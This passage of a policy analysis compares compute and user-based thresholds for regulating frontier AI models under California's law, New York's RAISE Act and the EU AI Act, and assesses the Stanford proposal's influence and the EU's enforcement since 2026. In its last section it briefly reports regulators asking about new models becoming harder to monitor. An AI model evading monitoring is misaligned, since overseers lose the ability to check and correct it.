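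Revenue is also a poor substitute for impact. A revenue threshold would cover a rich company with an unpopular model but miss a small company that gives away a widely used one. Revenue does show who can afford to comply, which is the first of Bruegel's two reasons for tiers. The law applies the revenue test only after the compute test, so it doesn't bring in large firms that merely experiment with AI. But a small developer of a very powerful model would still have lighter duties, which is the kind of gap the California report warned about.

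The law is also less adaptable than the report advised. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes that only the legislature can make.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, argue that compute thresholds such as California's will always catch some low-risk models and miss some dangerous ones. They also worry that developers might favour designs that need less compute, or stop training just below the threshold and release a model that is more biased and error-prone than it needed to be. Heim and Koessler saw less danger in this, because using less compute also reduces a model's capability, and with it some of the risk. But they conceded that more capable models may fail less often, and that nobody had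 the data to tell which effect was larger.

Even so, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn want a clear numerical rule, though they do not propose a replacement for compute. They think a test with several qualitative criteria would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. That objection also applies to having a regulator weigh seven measures of impact, but not to a single fixed threshold for the number of users.

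New York tried to close one of these gaps. Its RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from a frontier model, and it required a frontier model to have used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, amendments in March 2026 removed the distillation provision and the cost requirement and adopted California's language.

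## How much of the proposal is in the AI Act, and did Stanford influence it?

The AI Act contains much of what the Stanford group proposed, including two tiers and a threshold that officials can change without a new law. Officials may also take user numbers into account. But the Act reverses the proposal's priorities by making training compute the default test and impact secondary.

### Two routes into the upper tier

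Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is in the upper tier, as a model "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The European Commission can also designate a model, which means placing it in the upper tier by a formal decision. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for judging this:

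- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related figures such as the cost of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evidence of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
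- the number of registered end-users

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Reaching 10,000 business users triggers no such duty. It satisfies one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model.

Model A from the earlier example, with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would therefore enter the upper tier unless its developer persuaded the Commission that it posed no systemic risk. Model B, with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would stay in the lower tier unless the Commission designated it, even if all 40,000 of its business users were in the EU.

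A developer above the compute threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 deal, traces the right to contest to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. It suggests that negotiators may have included the right because they knew so little about the systemic risks of these models.

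The Commission can change the 10^25 figure and the criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers the law already gives it. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, would even allow thresholds that reflect "the number of users" a model may affect (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Commission could therefore move the rule much closer to the Stanford proposal without a new law from Parliament and the Council.

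It is less clear whether a popular but technically unremarkable model could qualify. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which seems to exclude a model that is merely widespread. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) points to other passages that treat wide reach as an alternative to high capability, and concludes that the Commission can legally take reach into account. Article 51 supports this conclusion, since it refers to "capabilities or an impact". Still, a developer whose model was placed in the upper tier for its user numbers alone could argue in court that the definition excludes it.

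### The choice of 10^25

Negotiators reached their political agreement on 8 December 2023, a week after Stanford published its proposal. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that compute entered the debate late and that the thresholds under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. A model the size of GPT-3 would have used more than 300 times the compute of the lowest threshold, while Model A would have fallen below the highest. This wide range suggests that negotiators did not agree on which models to cover.

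The analysis connects the rule to the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold for models that might be dangerous. The negotiators chose a threshold one tenth as high and used it to identify models that match the most advanced of their day. Such models are not always dangerous, and a dangerous model can fall behind them as the technology improves.

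The law professor Philipp Hacker thought the threshold was still much too high. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, two days after the deal, Hacker (2023) estimated that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. Hacker wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24 by delegated act, which would have brought in GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard. Hacker thought these models already posed safety and cybersecurity risks, and that the lower tier's duties on transparency and copyright were "toothless". Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that compliance would add about 1% to the cost of developing a model of that size.

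A threshold of 10^24 would also have put Model B in the upper tier. The proposed change would have covered some of the same models as a test based on users, though Hacker was not asking for such a test. GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT at its launch, and ChatGPT had passed 100 million users by January 2023. A threshold that left out GPT-3.5 missed one of the most widely used models of the period, the kind of gap the Stanford group wanted to avoid.

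### Three texts compared

On 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, Bommasani and colleagues published a comparison of Parliament's June 2023 position, their own proposal and the final law. They sorted each requirement in three ways:

- **Type:** whether developers must disclose information or take some other action.
- **Recipient:** whether disclosures go to public authorities, to companies building on the model or to the public.
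- **Scope:** whether the requirement covers all developers, only those with models posing systemic risk, or only those with open or closed models below that tier.

They counted 25 requirements in the Act, most of them disclosures to authorities or to companies building on the model. The only disclosure specific to general-purpose AI that developers must make public is a summary of the training data. Below the upper tier, the only duty besides disclosure concerns copyright. Developers in the upper tier must also evaluate their models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

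| | Parliament, June 2023 | Stanford, December 2023 | AI Act, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | One set of duties | Two tiers, with an exemption for developers with very few resources | Two tiers, with a partial exemption for open models |
| Main test for the upper tier | None | Demonstrated impact | Training compute |
| Main audience for disclosures | The public | The public | Authorities and companies building on the model |
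| Summary of training data | Focuses on copyrighted material | Covers the data generally | Covers the data generally |
| Maximum fine | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million | None specified | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The Act's disclosure duties cover much of the same information as the Stanford proposal's, but far fewer people can act on it, a difference the table may understate. Under the proposal, a journalist or an academic could have read about a model's capabilities and risks and compared it with other models, but a developer can meet most of the Act's disclosure duties without telling the public anything.

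Bommasani and colleagues also found that the Act gave independent auditors no right of access to models and had no system for users and other outsiders to report adverse events. Hacker had raised a similar complaint about access in December 2023 and wanted approved researchers to have access like that which the Digital Services Act gives them to large platforms' data. Without it, Hacker argued, outsiders could not verify a developer's own tests.

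The comparison is limited because the researchers were assessing how closely a law matched their own proposal. It also counts requirements, which gives a short disclosure the same weight as a demanding safety evaluation. But the method makes the differences easy to check, and the researchers reported several that were unfavourable to their proposal, including that the Act rejected its main test.

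Using estimates from Epoch AI, they identified eight models from seven developers that were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These included GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. The threshold therefore covered a model from Mistral, one of the European start-ups that France and Germany had tried to protect from the heavier duties.

### The evidence on influence

The Stanford group had opportunities to influence the negotiators. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they had "extensively engaged" with EU legislators in the months after June 2023, and Schaake was a former member of the European Parliament. However, the account of this engagement is the group's own and mentions no change that followed from a meeting. The group also did not claim credit for the parts of the Act that resemble its proposal.

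Most of those parts, including two tiers and adjustable thresholds, were under discussion in Brussels before 1 December. Spain had also used the phrase "high-impact" by then, and it remains in the Act's term "high impact capabilities".

The wording of the user criteria also suggests Spanish influence. Annex XIII counts registered business users and registered end-users, much as Spain's October plan did, whereas the Stanford group proposed counting paying customers. A likely source for the figure of 10,000 is the Digital Markets Act, which already used 10,000 business users in the EU as part of its test for dominant platforms. Of Stanford's seven measures of impact, only the numbers of customers and users have close equivalents in the annex. The measures without one include the three tied to high-risk systems, which were the most original.

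One change fits the Stanford proposal better than Spain's plan. Annex XIII counts the users of models, as Stanford had suggested, rather than the users of AI systems, as Spain wanted. But negotiators could have made this change simply by dropping Spain's separate class for widely used systems and keeping its user test. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* attributes the overall design to the Commission and the Spanish presidency, with substance from Parliament, structure from the Council and elements of the EU's two laws on online platforms.

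The dates do not rule out influence, because the Stanford researchers had been talking to legislators since the summer and some of their ideas may have reached the drafts before the group published them. Only the negotiators' accounts, or drafts that show when each phrase appeared, could establish whether they did. The published evidence indicates only that the proposal and the Act drew on many of the same ideas, and that the negotiators did not adopt the proposal's most distinctive one, which was to make demonstrated impact the main test for models.

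### A threshold under review

Compute became more important under the Act in July 2025, when the Commission issued guidelines that also used it to decide which models count as general-purpose. An earlier working paper suggested a threshold of about 10^22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final figure is 10^23 for models that can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A model the size of GPT-3 would qualify. Stanford's lower tier had no compute threshold.

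Hacker wanted to lower the threshold for the upper tier, but France and Germany have since pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, the part of the rule closest to Stanford's approach.

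In April, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. EU lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July kept it at 10^25. The Commission says the threshold is "currently under review".

The number of models above the line has grown considerably since Bommasani and colleagues counted eight. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put Epoch AI's count above 30, a secondhand figure that the site itself labelled weak.

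That many models would be well above what some advisers consider useful. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote, recommended using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. But an older model does not become less risky because newer ones use more compute. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, Model A would leave the upper tier even if millions of people depended on it, unless the Commission designated it under Annex XIII.

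### How the Commission could count users

It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has designated any model because of its user numbers. To designate models on this basis regularly, it would need data that developers below the compute threshold have no clear duty to provide. Röttger and colleagues, writing for the Commission's research centre but not on the Commission's behalf, worked out how the Commission might collect this data.

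They defined reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Every company that offers access to a model, whether or not it built the model, would report three monthly figures once it had enough users:

1. registered users of its chatbots and other interfaces
2. unique internet addresses, for interfaces that don't require registration
3. users who connect to the model through their own software

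Each figure would include only users who sent more than a set number of requests, to exclude people who try a model once. The authority would then add up the reports for each model. Suppose a company runs an app with 50,000 users on a model that another company hosts. The host would report one user, the app company, and the app company would report 50,000. The total would be 50,001, so counting the app company as a user would barely change it.

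This method would also work for open models offered through online services, which the Stanford group had found hard to track. The companies running those services would report the users, so the developer would not have to find them. Röttger and colleagues rejected easier substitutes such as download counts because these do not show how many people use a model in a given month. They also rejected surveys because most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

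The study suggested that reach should become relevant only when a model has millions of users. It proposed collecting reports for several months before setting the exact threshold, because nobody knew how many people in the EU used each model. Stanford had left its threshold blank for a similar reason in 2023. The study did not settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

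Its method measures how much a model is used, but not what it is used for. It would not count a job applicant ranked by an AI system, because the applicant never interacts with the model, and it deliberately leaves out use in critical settings such as healthcare. Stanford's count of high-risk systems would have given the Commission some of the missing information.

Röttger and colleagues were mainly concerned about biased or misleading answers. A slight political slant may hardly affect one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use the same model. The researchers considered such harms less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models, but almost certain to be happening already. The upper tier's duties do not fit these harms especially well. Protecting a model's parameters from theft, for example, does nothing about political bias. The researchers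 also found that the main categories of systemic risk in a draft of the code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply, all concerned advanced capabilities. But they judged most of the duties general enough to cover both kinds of risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, request access to a model for evaluation and require developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its AI Office discusses safety practices with the developer, and to use these powers if the talks are not enough.

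According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complainants, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. Outsiders can now report problems directly, which partly fills one of the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues had identified. Independent auditors still have no general right of access under the Act.

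In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern what highly capable models do, regardless of how many people use them.

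In an open letter that month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depended on what developers declared about themselves, and that the EU needed the means to check those claims, including compute figures. Heim and Koessler had listed being easy for outsiders to check as one advantage of a compute threshold, but the EU still has to build the capacity to do the checking.
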